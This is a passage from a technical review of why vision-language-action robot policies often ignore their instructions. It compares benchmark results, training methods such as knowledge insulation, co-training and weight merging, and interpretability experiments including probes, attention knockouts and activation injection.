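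The researchers fine-tuned nine policies on demonstrations of each type of task and tested them on 500 new trials per type. The table gives averages in per cent for five of the policies. QwenGR00T joins Qwen3-VL to an action expert like GR00T's.

| Policy | Grasped any block | Chose correctly, four options | Chose correctly, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.7 | 27.6 | 15.9 |
| π0 | 98.4 | 18.9 | 6.5 |
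| GR00T N1.7 | 98.1 | 18.5 | 6.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| QwenGR00T | 95.1 | 19.5 | 1.9 |
| Random choice | – | 25 | 10 |

The policies learned to grasp blocks but not to pick the right one. To separate the two skills, the researchers calculate

score = (T/G − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where T is the share of trials with the correct block, G the share with any block, and N the number of options. Random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1. π0.5 has the highest average, at 0.05. Replacing the blocks with toy cars, shoes and other everyday objects made little difference to the two policies tested that way.

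Surprisingly, many of these results are worse than chance. If the right answer is equally likely to be any of four blocks, a robot that ignores the question should still be right a quarter of the time, even if it always prefers the same block. On ten-option general knowledge questions, QwenGR00T grasped a block in 96.8% of trials but was right in only 0.6%, which is three correct choices where chance would give about 48. Either the right answers were not evenly spread over the blocks, or something in the questions biased the policy toward wrong blocks. In both cases the chance level is an unreliable baseline, so π0.5's small lead over it is weak evidence that the policy understood anything.

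The low scores also don't prove that robot training destroyed the VLM's knowledge. Language models usually solve word problems by writing out the steps, and these policies had to answer without writing anything. The policies could also have memorised which block went with each recorded scene instead of learning to do the arithmetic, since the arithmetic training set has only 500 questions and each policy trained on millions of samples.

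A further experiment by Yu, Zhang and colleagues addresses the first of these doubts. They trained a version of the Qwen policy to write out its reasoning and name the right block before moving. Its average success rose from 10.7% to 16.0%, still slightly below the 17.5% expected from random choice. In about 90% of the arithmetic trials in which the policy grasped a block but failed, its written answer was correct but the robot took a different block. The action expert did not use the written answer, so this failure lies in the connection between the backbone and the action, and keeping the VLM's knowledge intact would not have fixed it.

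### Why a new action expert disturbs the backbone

Driess and colleagues argue that the usual way of attaching an action expert harms the backbone. The backbone is already trained, but the action expert starts with random weights. During training, the error in the predicted motion passes backwards through the action expert and determines how the backbone's weights change. While the expert's weights are still random, these changes have little to do with improving the backbone. The backbone starts adapting to an expert that is itself about to change, and may lose what it learned from the web.

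The simplest way to protect the backbone is to freeze it, but the researchers found that a frozen VLM did not provide the information the action expert needed. Their method, knowledge insulation, keeps training the backbone but with a different training signal.

The first part blocks the action expert's errors. The expert gets its information from the backbone through attention. Each token forms a query and compares it with the keys of other tokens, and the closeness of the match determines how much of each token's value it takes in. For the action tokens, knowledge insulation computes

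[P_ab, P_aa] = softmax([Q_a · sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a · K_aᵀ])

E_a = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. The subscript b marks tokens that the backbone processes, such as the image and the instruction, and a marks the action expert's own tokens. P contains the attention weights and E_a is the result. The operator sg, for "stop-gradient", leaves its input unchanged when the network runs but treats it as a constant when training computes weight updates. The action expert therefore receives everything the backbone computes from the instruction, but its errors cannot alter the backbone. Backbone tokens never attend to action tokens, so no information flows from the action expert to the backbone.

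By itself, this would amount to freezing the backbone. The second part supplies a replacement signal by having the backbone predict the same movements as discrete FAST tokens. The total loss is

L = −Σ log p(next token) + α · ‖flow-matching error‖²

The first term trains the backbone and the second trains the action expert. The backbone predicts action tokens the same way it predicts words, so the correction doesn't have to pass through a new, randomly initialized network. Because the two terms affect separate weights, the team can set α to 1 without tuning it.

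The discrete tokens and the continuous actions must not attend to each other. Otherwise the action expert could learn during training to copy the movement from the tokens, which are absent when the robot runs. At run time only the action expert produces movements, which keeps the policy fast.

The backbone also trains on image captions, questions about images, object locations, and robot recordings paired with a text description of the next step. Predicting two kinds of action increases training computation by about 20%, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform similarly at clearing a table.

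### Which policies followed commands

Driess and colleagues retrained several earlier designs on their own data and compared their follow rates, which count attempts as well as successes. The table shows the order they found. "Joint training" is their method without the stop-gradient, so both the action tokens and the action expert change the backbone.

| Training method | What changes the backbone | Language following |
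|---|---|---|
| π0 | Action expert's errors | Poor |
| Joint training, robot data only | Action expert's errors and action tokens | Poor |
| Joint training with image-and-text data | The same, plus text answers | Good |
| π0-FAST | Action tokens | Good |
| Knowledge insulation | Action tokens, with or without text answers | Good |
| Frozen backbone | Nothing | Not viable (0% task performance) |

When told to put a spoon in a bin, for instance, π0 picked up a piece of rubbish instead. The contrast was clearest when the robot had to put items in a kitchen drawer in a room it had never been in. On that task, blocking the action expert's errors with a stop-gradient improved language following over both π0 and joint training on robot data alone. A jointly trained policy also followed commands well when its training included image-and-text data, so the stop-gradient is not the only way to protect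 language following. The image-and-text data mattered most when the robot had to handle kinds of objects that were not in its robot training.

Another design, Transfusion, supports this explanation. It generates continuous actions inside the backbone and adds almost no new weights. It followed commands better than π0, as one would expect if random weights cause the problem.

The evidence is limited because each policy had only ten trials per task and all the comparisons come from the company that developed the method. Some of π0's deficit may be due to slow learning, since the researchers compared policies after equal numbers of training steps in at least some of the tests. On tabletop tasks from DROID, the insulated policy scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09.

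The π0-FAST result also shows that a text test is a poor guide to instruction following. Like OpenVLA, π0-FAST learns from robot data alone. Aissi and colleagues found that a version of it answered 9.9% of questions correctly on VQAv2, a general test of questions about pictures, compared with 53.8% for PaliGemma, the VLM it started from. Yet π0-FAST was among the best at following commands. The two teams used different checkpoints, but it seems that a policy can lose most of its ability to answer questions and still follow commands.

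### Does freezing work after all?

The 0% for a frozen backbone suggests that robot training has to change the VLM. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) got very different results on LIBERO in *From Pixels to Actions*. They compared Qwen3-VL with their own model, NEO-VLA, which has no separate vision encoder and feeds small patches of the image almost directly into the language model. The table gives success rates in per cent.

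| Backbone | Parts trained | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Action expert | 71.4 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Action expert and vision encoder | 91.8 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Everything | 92.2 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 78.6 |
| NEO-VLA | Action expert | 89.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 85.4 |
| NEO-VLA | Everything | 95.6 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

LIBERO is much easier than the drawer and shirt-folding tasks, the two on which a frozen backbone failed. Fan and colleagues also first trained all their models for 75,000 steps on Open X-Embodiment, which may account for part of the difference.

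Freezing Qwen3-VL lowered its score by 20.8 points on Spatial but only 3.0 on Goal, the one suite where the robot needs the instruction. The pretrained language model could already tell Goal's ten instructions apart. It mostly lacked visual detail, and training the vision encoder supplied nearly all of that while leaving the language model unchanged. This is a promising way to avoid damaging the language model, although the researchers tested it only with the instructions used in training.

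Yu, Lian and colleagues instead build their policy from two copies of the same VLM, one frozen and one trainable. In every layer, the trainable copy attends to the frozen copy's keys and values as well as its own, and a stop-gradient keeps gradients from reaching the frozen copy. With Qwen3-VL, this design raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 64.5%. Two trainable copies reached 58.8%, so the gain did not come only from the extra size.

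SimplerEnv's scenes largely show what the task is, however, so the improvement may have little to do with language. The researchers also tested a real robot that had learned to pick up red, green and blue blocks. When asked for a yellow block, the twin policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials and the ordinary policy in 9, a gap that could be due to chance. When told to pick up all the blocks, the twin policy succeeded in three trials and the ordinary policy in none.

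### The disagreement over co-training

Co-training means mixing image-and-text data into the robot training so that the backbone keeps using its earlier abilities. Four teams tried it and came to different conclusions.

| Study | Image-and-text data | Protection from the new action expert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TwinBrainVLA* | Picture questions, in equal proportion to robot data | None | Question scores still fell steeply |
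| *RoboSemanticBench* | Questions about robot tasks, one for every two robot samples, with a loss weight of 0.1 | None | Correct block in 8.2% of trials, against 10.7% without co-training |
| Driess and colleagues | Captions, picture questions and object locations | Stop-gradient | Better at following commands about unfamiliar objects |
| Fan and colleagues | A broad mixture, added every second step, with a loss weight of 0.1 | Expert trained first, with the backbone frozen | Question scores changed by at most 1.6 points |

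The failure in *TwinBrainVLA* concerns answering questions, while the success reported by Driess and colleagues concerns following commands. Both can be true, since π0-FAST follows commands well but cannot answer questions. The result from *RoboSemanticBench* adds little, because the policy was already choosing blocks less accurately than chance before co-training. The two negative studies also share several authors and the same software, so they are not independent.

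The question scores in *TwinBrainVLA* and NEO-VLA still conflict. The order of training may explain this better than the weight of the text loss, which is only 0.1 in NEO-VLA. Fan and colleagues trained the action expert for 113,400 steps before they let it change the backbone, so the expert no longer had random weights by then. This fits Driess and colleagues' account of the damage and the finding in *APT* that training the action expert first made a policy better with unfamiliar objects.

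The amount and variety of data may also matter. NEO-VLA's robot data consists of more than two million recordings from nine families of public datasets, whereas *TwinBrainVLA* used two datasets. No one has varied these factors one at a time. Yu, Lian and colleagues state their conclusion more mildly in places, writing that co-training eases the symptoms without solving the problem.

Co-training does not guarantee that a released policy can still answer questions. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 was co-trained, yet it scored poorly on nearly every test that Hancock and colleagues gave it. One possible reason is that a later round of training on robot data alone can undo what co-training preserved.

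Fan and colleagues go further and argue that preserving the VLM's understanding makes the robot's actions more robust. They trained on tidy RoboTwin scenes and tested in scenes with random clutter and lighting. The co-trained policy succeeded in 69.4% of trials, while the policy that continued training on robot data alone succeeded in 10.7% and could no longer produce valid text. This difference is weak evidence about instruction following, because a policy can do RoboTwin's tasks without any instruction.

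On LIBERO-PRO, NEO-VLA succeeded in 98.0% of trials with reworded instructions but in only 6.3% when the task itself changed. X-VLA did about as well on changed tasks (6.8%) and π0.5 did worse (0.8%). NEO-VLA had kept almost all its ability to answer questions, yet it usually failed to do something new in a familiar setting.

### Writing actions as ordinary text

Hancock and colleagues try to prevent forgetting by making robot data resemble the text the VLM was pretrained on. Their method, VLM2VLA, writes each action as a string of ordinary numbers. Before robot training, the VLM assigned these strings a much higher probability than it assigned to sequences of the rare tokens that other policies use for actions. The researchers reasoned that if robot data differed less from the pretraining text, learning it would require smaller changes to the weights.

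They relabelled recordings from BridgeData V2 with the help of Gemini, so that the policy learns to write three things in turn. It first names a subtask, such as moving to the carrot. It then describes the direction of movement, such as "move down and slightly forward", and finally writes the numbers. As an equation,

p(subtask, motion, action | image, instruction) = p(subtask | image, instruction) × p(motion | subtask, image) × p(action | motion, subtask, image)

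The last two factors do not contain the original instruction, so the instruction can affect the movement only through the subtask the policy generates.

The team trained the policy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The policy kept more than 85% of the VLM's performance on questions about images. On AI2D, for example, the score fell from 78.5% to 74.0%.

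An otherwise identical control version replaced the ten digits with ten rare tokens. It scored 74.1% on AI2D, so the preservation came mainly from LoRA rather than from writing actions as text. But the control version did worse on the robot. When told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the control version in 30%. The form of the actions therefore seems to have affected how well the policy could use the knowledge it kept from the VLM.

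VLM2VLA also beat OpenVLA by a wide margin when the robot was told in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi to pick up a carrot, with two other objects on the table. This comparison is less well controlled, because VLM2VLA started from a larger VLM that was already better at Chinese. On simple tasks from the training data, OpenVLA did best.

The method is currently impractical for most robots. Writing one set of actions took a median of 6.1 seconds, and the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it. The method also needed a separate Gemini model to detect when each subtask was complete.

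### Merging the original weights back in

All the methods so far act during training. Aissi and colleagues repair a finished policy by combining its weights with those of the VLM it came from. For each layer, they subtract the VLM's weights from the policy's to find out what robot training changed. Singular value decomposition then splits this difference into separate components, from the largest to the smallest. The merged weights are

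θ_merged = θ_VLM + Σ αₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each term σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ is one component of the change, and αₖ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to keep. The layer is the original VLM's if every αₖ is 0 and the policy's if every αₖ is 1. The method learns only these coefficients, about 380,000 for a network with three billion weights. Training adjusts them so that the merged model imitates the policy's actions on LIBERO and the VLM's captions of the same scenes.

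| Model | Captions (ROUGE-L) | Picture questions (VQAv2, %) | LIBERO success, Spatial / Goal / Object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (original VLM) | 33.6 | 53.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| π0.5 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 88.0 / 90.0 / 96.0 |
| π0.5, merged | 29.5 | 48.7 | 89.3 / 88.1 / 93.3 |
| π0-FAST | 1.2 | 9.9 | 70.0 / 82.0 / 88.0 |
| π0-FAST, merged | 18.6 | 28.9 | 61.2 / 73.1 / 79.8 |

For π0.5, merging restored most of the text ability and barely reduced the robot's performance. One set of weights can evidently do both jobs, so learning to act does not have to cause forgetting. This does not show that π0.5 still had the knowledge before merging, because merging brings back the VLM's own weights.

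When the researchers averaged the policy with the original VLM, the robot never completed a task, even with 70% of the weight on the policy. They also tried keeping only the largest components of the change in each layer. Success stayed at 0% with 16 or fewer components and exceeded 90% only with at least 1,024. Robot training therefore makes many small changes throughout the network. Captioning needed far fewer components, so the researchers infer that the language-related changes are concentrated in a few of them. This inference is weaker, because leaving out a component returns that part of the layer to the original VLM, which could already write captions.

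The merged π0.5 can still distinguish LIBERO-Goal's ten instructions. Aissi and colleagues did not test whether it follows a changed instruction better than the unmerged π0.5 does. That comparison would directly test whether recovering the VLM's abilities improves instruction following.

### Good followers that fail on LIBERO

π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT followed commands well in the tests by Driess and colleagues, but they do badly when the instruction changes in a familiar LIBERO scene. π0, the poor follower, did better than π0-FAST on LangGap's new tasks and better than OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-CF. If damage from the action expert were the main cause of failure everywhere, π0 should have come last.

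Narrow fine-tuning is the most likely explanation. Most LIBERO scenes have only one task, whereas the table-clearing test has many objects. If the training recordings resemble that test, the image does not determine which object comes next, so the policy has to learn to use the command.

Differences in the policies and the scoring also contribute. Driess and colleagues trained their own version of OpenVLA-OFT without FiLM, a component that feeds the instruction into the image processing, so the two teams tested different policies under one name. Omitting FiLM is unlikely to improve language following, however. LangGap counts only finished tasks, and π0-FAST scored poorly there even on the original tasks, so poor execution may explain some of its failures. It can't explain all of them, because π0-FAST nearly always reached for the wrong place in the LIBERO-Object trials by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

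π0 followed commands poorly in the tests by Driess and colleagues because of how its backbone was trained. Narrow data cannot explain the result, since the other policies learned from the same robot recordings. Backbone training and narrow data can both cause poor instruction following, and narrow data seems to be the main cause when each scene has only one task.

π0.5 offers a partial test of what happens when a policy with a protected backbone goes through narrow fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence first trained it with action tokens and image-and-text data, and added the action expert only in a later stage. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, it touched the named object in LIBERO-CF barely more often than π0 did. The test is only partial, because in that later stage the action expert's errors could reach the backbone.

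A policy with full knowledge insulation would be a better test. Driess and colleagues fine-tuned one on LIBERO and reported success rates of 85.8% to 98.0% on the four usual suites, but they reported results only for the original instructions. They say their method's language following is "still far from perfect", and suspect that correlations in the training data lead the policy to ignore some commands.

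## Is the instruction lost, or present but unused?

When a robot told to fetch the milk picks up the ketchup, its network may have lost the word "milk" somewhere in its layers, or it may have kept the word without using it to decide where to move the arm. The robot does the same thing in both cases, so researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on.

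### What each tool can show

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations. To test whether a layer contains the name of the requested object, a researcher runs the policy with many instructions, records the activations x for each, and fits a matrix W and an offset b so that the largest entry of xW + b corresponds to the right object. If the probe identifies the right object on held-out examples, the information is present in that layer. The probe is not part of the policy, though, so its success doesn't show that the policy uses the information.

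Researchers can also estimate a policy's action before its last layer. A policy uses a fixed output step to convert its last layer's activations into actions, and applying that step to an earlier layer gives a rough estimate of the action at that point. If changing only the instruction changes this estimate, the instruction affects the computation, though the change may not be toward the correct action.

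Attention weights suggest where information flows in the model, but a token with a small weight can still determine what the robot does. An attention knockout is a stronger test, because the researcher blocks chosen connections and runs the robot without them. If the robot fails, either it needed those connections or the block disrupted it in some other way.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations are enough to change the behaviour. A researcher saves a layer's activations while the instruction names the milk, then inserts them into a run in the same scene where the instruction names the ketchup. If the arm now heads for the milk, the inserted activations caused the change. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) replaces only what the action expert receives from the backbone, and measures how far the predicted path shifts towards the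 one the policy produces when asked for the other object.

Probes show only that information is present, while knockouts and patching test whether it has an effect. The two can differ in practice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports that the size of a change in a layer's activations does not always match the size of its effect on the action.

### The name of the object survives

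Jiang and colleagues probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in the scenes where they had swapped the target's name. Ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six possible targets each gave 60 combinations of scene and target, and six real scenes gave 36. They averaged the activations for each combination over the instruction's tokens and trained a probe to identify the requested object from these averages. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples was close to 100% both before and after fine-tuning. Yet the fine-tuned policies approached the newly named object in at most 13% of trials.

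This rules out a complete loss of the object's name, but it is weaker evidence than the accuracy suggests. The probe reads the positions where the words enter the network, and the object's name is the only part of the sentence that varies. Each layer adds to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so the name could remain readable even if the network never used it. Recovering the word "milk" also doesn't show that the network has linked the word to the right object in the image. Jiang and colleagues note both limits. A probe on the action expert's activations would be more informative.

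*Not All Features Are Created Equal* goes further on similar evidence, concluding that grounding is intact. Its probes identify the category of prompt, such as correct, blank or negated, with over 99% accuracy. But a probe can recognise a blank or negated prompt even if the model does not link names to objects.

Reading out actions from intermediate layers gave Jiang and colleagues some evidence of an effect. They measured

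D = (1/d) · ‖â_new − â_original‖²

where the two â terms are the actions read out at the same layer and flow-matching step with the new and the original instruction, and d is the number of values compared. For each of their four policies, they took one successful LIBERO-Object trial and recomputed the actions at every point where the policy planned a new chunk. The images, robot state and noise stayed the same. Random sentences generally changed the actions most, followed by the name of another object on the table, and then by a noun for something absent.

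The names of objects on the table had all appeared in training, which may be why they had more effect than the absent nouns. But D measures only the size of a change, so a policy that reached for the place where the milk used to stand would also have a large D.

#### From grouping by object to grouping by scene

Fine-tuning also changed which instructions produced similar activations. Jiang and colleagues plotted π0.5's activations with UMAP, which places similar data points close together on a two-dimensional map. Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object clustered together in every layer they inspected. Afterwards, instructions still clustered by object in the first layer, but they clustered by scene in the middle layers. In the last layer they were more scattered, though still partly clustered by object.

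To put numbers on this, they split the activations into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation the scene explains beyond what the object explains:

U_scene = R²(scene and object) − R²(object alone)

R² is the share of variation explained, and U_object is defined the same way with the roles reversed. After fine-tuning, U_scene rose and U_object fell for all 12 components, at every layer analysed from the second onwards.

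One would expect this after training with one task per scene. It could explain how the name remains readable while the scene determines the movement. But a small part of the variation can still control the action, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the regrouping causes the failures.

### How the instruction reaches the action

If the name is present, the next possibility is that little of it gets through to the action. Jiang and colleagues estimated each input token's contribution as

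s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_k ‖e_ik‖

where e_ij is everything that action token i takes in from input token j through attention, added up over all layers. They then summed the shares of the instruction's tokens. For π0.5, the instruction contributed 25.6–27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 18.5–23.4%, about 12% and 13.5%.

They call this contribution weak, but on LIBERO it is a quarter of the total, far more than the instruction's share of the tokens (around ten, compared with hundreds for the images). Even a small contribution can have a large effect. On RoboTwin, the instruction's contribution in π0.5 was only 1.7%, but replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered the success rate by about 24 points.

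Jiang and colleagues also show where the instruction's tokens attend in the image. When they changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the tokens naming the target in π0.5 still attended to the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it. This suggests that the network failed to connect the new name with the right bottle, but it is a single example.

#### Blocking the routes

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, tested the routes directly with attention knockouts. They added a mask M to the attention calculation:

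softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

Q, K and V are again the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query and key. M is 0 for connections they kept and −∞ for those they blocked, which sets the blocked attention weights to zero. They could stop the action tokens from attending to the text or the images, or stop the text and images from attending to each other beforehand. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 200 trials per suite.

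| Policy | Blocked connections | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| π0.5 | Actions to text | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| π0.5 | Between text and images | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Both of these | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | Actions to images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 75.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
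| OpenVLA | Actions to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Actions to images | 44.0 | 32.5 | 16.0 | 1.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies mainly on a route from vision to action, which limits the role of language. The Goal column suggests instead that the instruction reaches the action through the image tokens, which have already taken in information from the text. π0.5 needs the instruction to choose among the Goal suite's ten tasks, yet its success does not drop when its action tokens cannot attend to the text. Its success falls to about chance when text and images cannot exchange information beforehand.

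This also weakens the case that the instruction contributes little. The measure used by Jiang and colleagues counts only what the action tokens take directly from the text, so it treats any instruction information that arrives through the image tokens as visual.

On every suite, blocking both of π0.5's language routes gives success rates within 11 points of those Fang and colleagues obtained with blank instructions, which supports the idea that these are the main routes. On the Long suite, however, blocking both routes gives a much higher success rate than blocking either one alone, so some of the failures must come from disruption rather than missing information.

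OpenVLA's image tokens come before the text and cannot attend to it, so they cannot pass the instruction on to the actions. Its zero success rates without text are still hard to interpret. The knockout also removed the fixed words around the instruction, and a policy that lacked only the instruction should have completed some of the tasks that can be inferred from the scene.

### Injecting the activations of another task

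*Not All Features Are Created Equal* uses a much larger intervention. It covers five VLA policies, a small policy without language as a control, and more than 420,000 trials. In the main experiment, the researchers recorded a policy's activations during task A. They then started task B in a different scene, with B's instruction, and overwrote the activations at every time step t:

H_t(B) ← H_t(A)

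For π0.5, they did this in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. It reproduced A's motion in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes.

To decide which task a motion resembles, they compare the direction of the action at each step with the actions recorded for A and B:

Δ_t = cos(injected action, A's action) − cos(injected action, B's action)

A positive Δ_t means the action is more like A's. A step counts as a tie if Δ_t is within 0.05 of zero. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps in which Δ_t is positive, or P(Δ_t > 0.05 given |Δ_t| > 0.05). A second version is the share of all steps, including ties, in which Δ_t is positive. The table gives both as percentages.

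| Policy | Override rate, without ties | Override rate, with ties | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

How ties are treated hardly affects the result for π0.5 but completely changes the one for X-VLA. With ties included and the same measure as for π0.5, X-VLA's rate is only 39.5%. X-VLA's 52.8% in the table and GR00T's 6.7% both come from comparing the gripper's velocity. Only 5.6% of GR00T's cases were ties on that measure, so most of its drop comes from the change of measure.

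The researchers attribute SmolVLA's lower rate of 52.1% to the way its VLM and action expert alternate. But for technical reasons they replaced only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, a weaker intervention than the one on π0.5. The 52.1% is also an average of two experiments, with 78.6% for injection into the expert and 25.6% for injection into the VLM.

#### Why the 99.6% is less surprising than it looks

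The researchers interpret these results as evidence that policies store movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that the scene selects which movement to use. In π0.5, though, little computation remains after the expert's last two layers, so overwriting them is close to overwriting the action itself. The researchers report that if they also reuse A's starting noise, the output matches A's recorded action exactly. Neither scene B nor its instruction could then change the movement, even in a policy that normally used both perfectly.

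Random activations of the same size didn't produce A's movement, so the content of the injected activations matters. Mixing in A's activations at half strength still produced the movement in 34 of 35 trials. These controls show that the last layers hold the movement in nearly finished form, but not whether the scene or the instruction selected it.

The test on a physical arm has the same limitation. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks and swapped activations between two of them, stacking blocks and putting a plush toy in a bowl. With activations from the block task injected, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials, even though its instruction was about the toy. With activations from the toy task injected, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials, even though its instruction was about the blocks. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without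 injection, it never performed the wrong task in 49 trials.

The researchers then moved the object from the injected task by 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. A replayed movement would go there regardless of what the policy had learned. Without injection, the policy reached the object in its new position, so on this robot the replay caused the arm to go to the old one.

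### Does the policy use what a probe finds?

A probe can detect information that the policy never uses, and one experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* seems to show this. The researchers found 20 of the 1,024 values in the last layer of π0.5's action expert that helped a classifier tell four tasks apart, and replaced them with the values from another task. Success at the original task stayed at 100% for three of five task pairs and was 67% for a fourth, so these values did not seem to determine which task the policy performed. However, replacing 15 values linked to the movement itself did equally little harm, so the changes may have been too small to have any effect.

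The strongest evidence that policies use the encoded instruction comes from editing the backbone's activations. The researchers replaced each instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. Then, at one layer, they added back the average difference between the activations for the true instruction and the filler. For π0.5, they reduced this difference to a single direction shared by all the edited positions. The table gives successes out of total trials.

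| Input | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA | SmolVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 91/100 | 86/90 | 46/50 | 30/30 |
| Filler | 12/150 | 3/100 | 2/90 | 0/50 | 6/30 |
| Filler with the edit | 113/150 | 93/100 | 50/90 | 26/50 | 8/30 |
| Filler with a random edit of the same size | 6/150 | 10/100 | 3/90 | 0/150 | 6/30 |

SmolVLA's tasks came from LIBERO-Object, and the other policies' tasks came from LIBERO-Goal. In four of the five policies, the edit restored much or all of the policy's ability to carry out the chosen task, and an edit taken from a different task did not. The activations that represent the instruction can therefore select the action.

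This experiment supplies a goal that the text leaves out, in a scene where the policy has already learned to carry out that goal, so it doesn't test whether a goal can override a conflicting learned behavior. To test that with the milk, researchers would edit the backbone in the ketchup's scene and record which object the robot picks up.

#### When the scene leaves the task open

The policies in this paper depend most on language when the scene does not identify the task. Without an instruction, X-VLA succeeded in 60% of trials on LIBERO-Object, where the objects reveal the task, and 10% on LIBERO-Goal. GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 70% and 0%, respectively. SmolVLA, however, failed all 500 LIBERO-Object trials without an instruction. Its MetaWorld version still succeeded in 82% of easy tasks with no instruction, so the LIBERO version probably failed because the input was unfamiliar.

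The paper also argues that π0.5 needs an object's name to start moving, but that the name does not determine where it goes. When only the name changed, the gripper's average final position did not differ significantly. Final position is a poor test on LIBERO-Object, because every task ends at the basket. The claim also conflicts with the finding by Zhang, Li and colleagues that a new name usually sends π0.5 to the place where that object stood in training.

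### Unused or forgotten?

On the "forgotten" account, robot training has damaged the VLM's knowledge of words and objects. A policy should then have trouble with the affected words in every scene, including scenes where it has to rely on the instruction. Preserving or restoring the backbone should help, but giving the instruction more influence should not. On the "unused" account, the knowledge is still there but does not determine the action. A policy should then respond to an instruction in one scene and ignore a similar one in another, and a little training should be able to restore the response without teaching any new words.

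Much of the evidence from familiar scenes suggests that the instruction is present but unused. The π0.5 network usually ignores a new target in LIBERO-Object, but the same network chooses correctly among ten instructions in LIBERO-Goal. In real-robot tests by Fang and colleagues, two demonstrations of each alternative task greatly improved success, though two are hardly enough to teach a policy what a basketball is. The policy that wrote down the correct answer and then picked up a different block is an even clearer case.

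Forgetting explains other results better. Driess and colleagues found that image-and-text data helped most with kinds of objects missing from the robot data. During pretraining, before any narrow fine-tuning, π0 also lost much of the VLM's link between an object's name and its position in the image.

When a robot reaches for the milk's old position, the instruction is neither clearly lost nor clearly unused. The word "milk" still guides the arm, but it now refers to a place instead of an object. Fine-tuning may have overwritten the link between the word and the milk's appearance, or the link may have survived while the action expert learned to rely on the remembered place.

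Both accounts can be true of the same policy, and each problem can make the other worse. If the backbone no longer links the word "milk" to the milk's location, the word does little to help the action expert predict actions, so the expert will learn to depend on the scene. If the scene already predicts every action in the training data, training on that data does nothing to preserve the link in the backbone.

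A more direct test would check whether the activations that the action expert receives encode the named object's position, not just its name. A researcher would change the instruction in a familiar scene and train a probe to locate the new target from those activations. If the probe failed, the backbone probably had not computed the target's position. If the probe succeeded but the arm still went to the old target, patching the activations could show whether they affect the expert's actions at all.

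## What makes robot policies follow instructions better?

If a policy encodes its instruction but doesn't use it, protecting the VLM will not be enough. A method must also make the policy's actions depend on the instruction. Papers report higher success rates for most of the proposed methods, but if a policy can solve the benchmark from the images alone, a higher rate may only mean that the robot has become better at grasping. The convincing evidence comes from scenes where only the instruction identifies the task, especially when the policy gets a new instruction in a scene where it has learned to do a different task.

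### More tasks in each scene

The obvious remedy for scenes with only one task is to record more tasks in them. Hou and Zhao tried this with 16 of the 59 tasks they had added to LIBERO. They used a scripted controller to produce about 150 demonstrations of each task, then fine-tuned π0.5 with low-rank adaptation on five data mixtures. The table gives percentage success rates on the new tasks in each mixture.

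| Training tasks | Demonstrations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 56 | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 5 new, 1 standard | 300 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| 5 new, 40 standard | about 2,000 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 new | about 2,400 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 new, 40 standard | 4,093 | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The 90% result does not show whether the policy used language, because the policy was trained and tested on a single task and could have succeeded without reading the instruction. Hou and Zhao attribute the result to memorisation.

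The five new tasks, on which the robot succeeded in 14 of 50 trials (28%), are a better test, though a small one. If the tasks share a scene, as the description suggests, a policy that ignored the instruction could average at most 20%. A policy with a true success rate of 20% would succeed in at least 14 of 50 trials about one time in nine.

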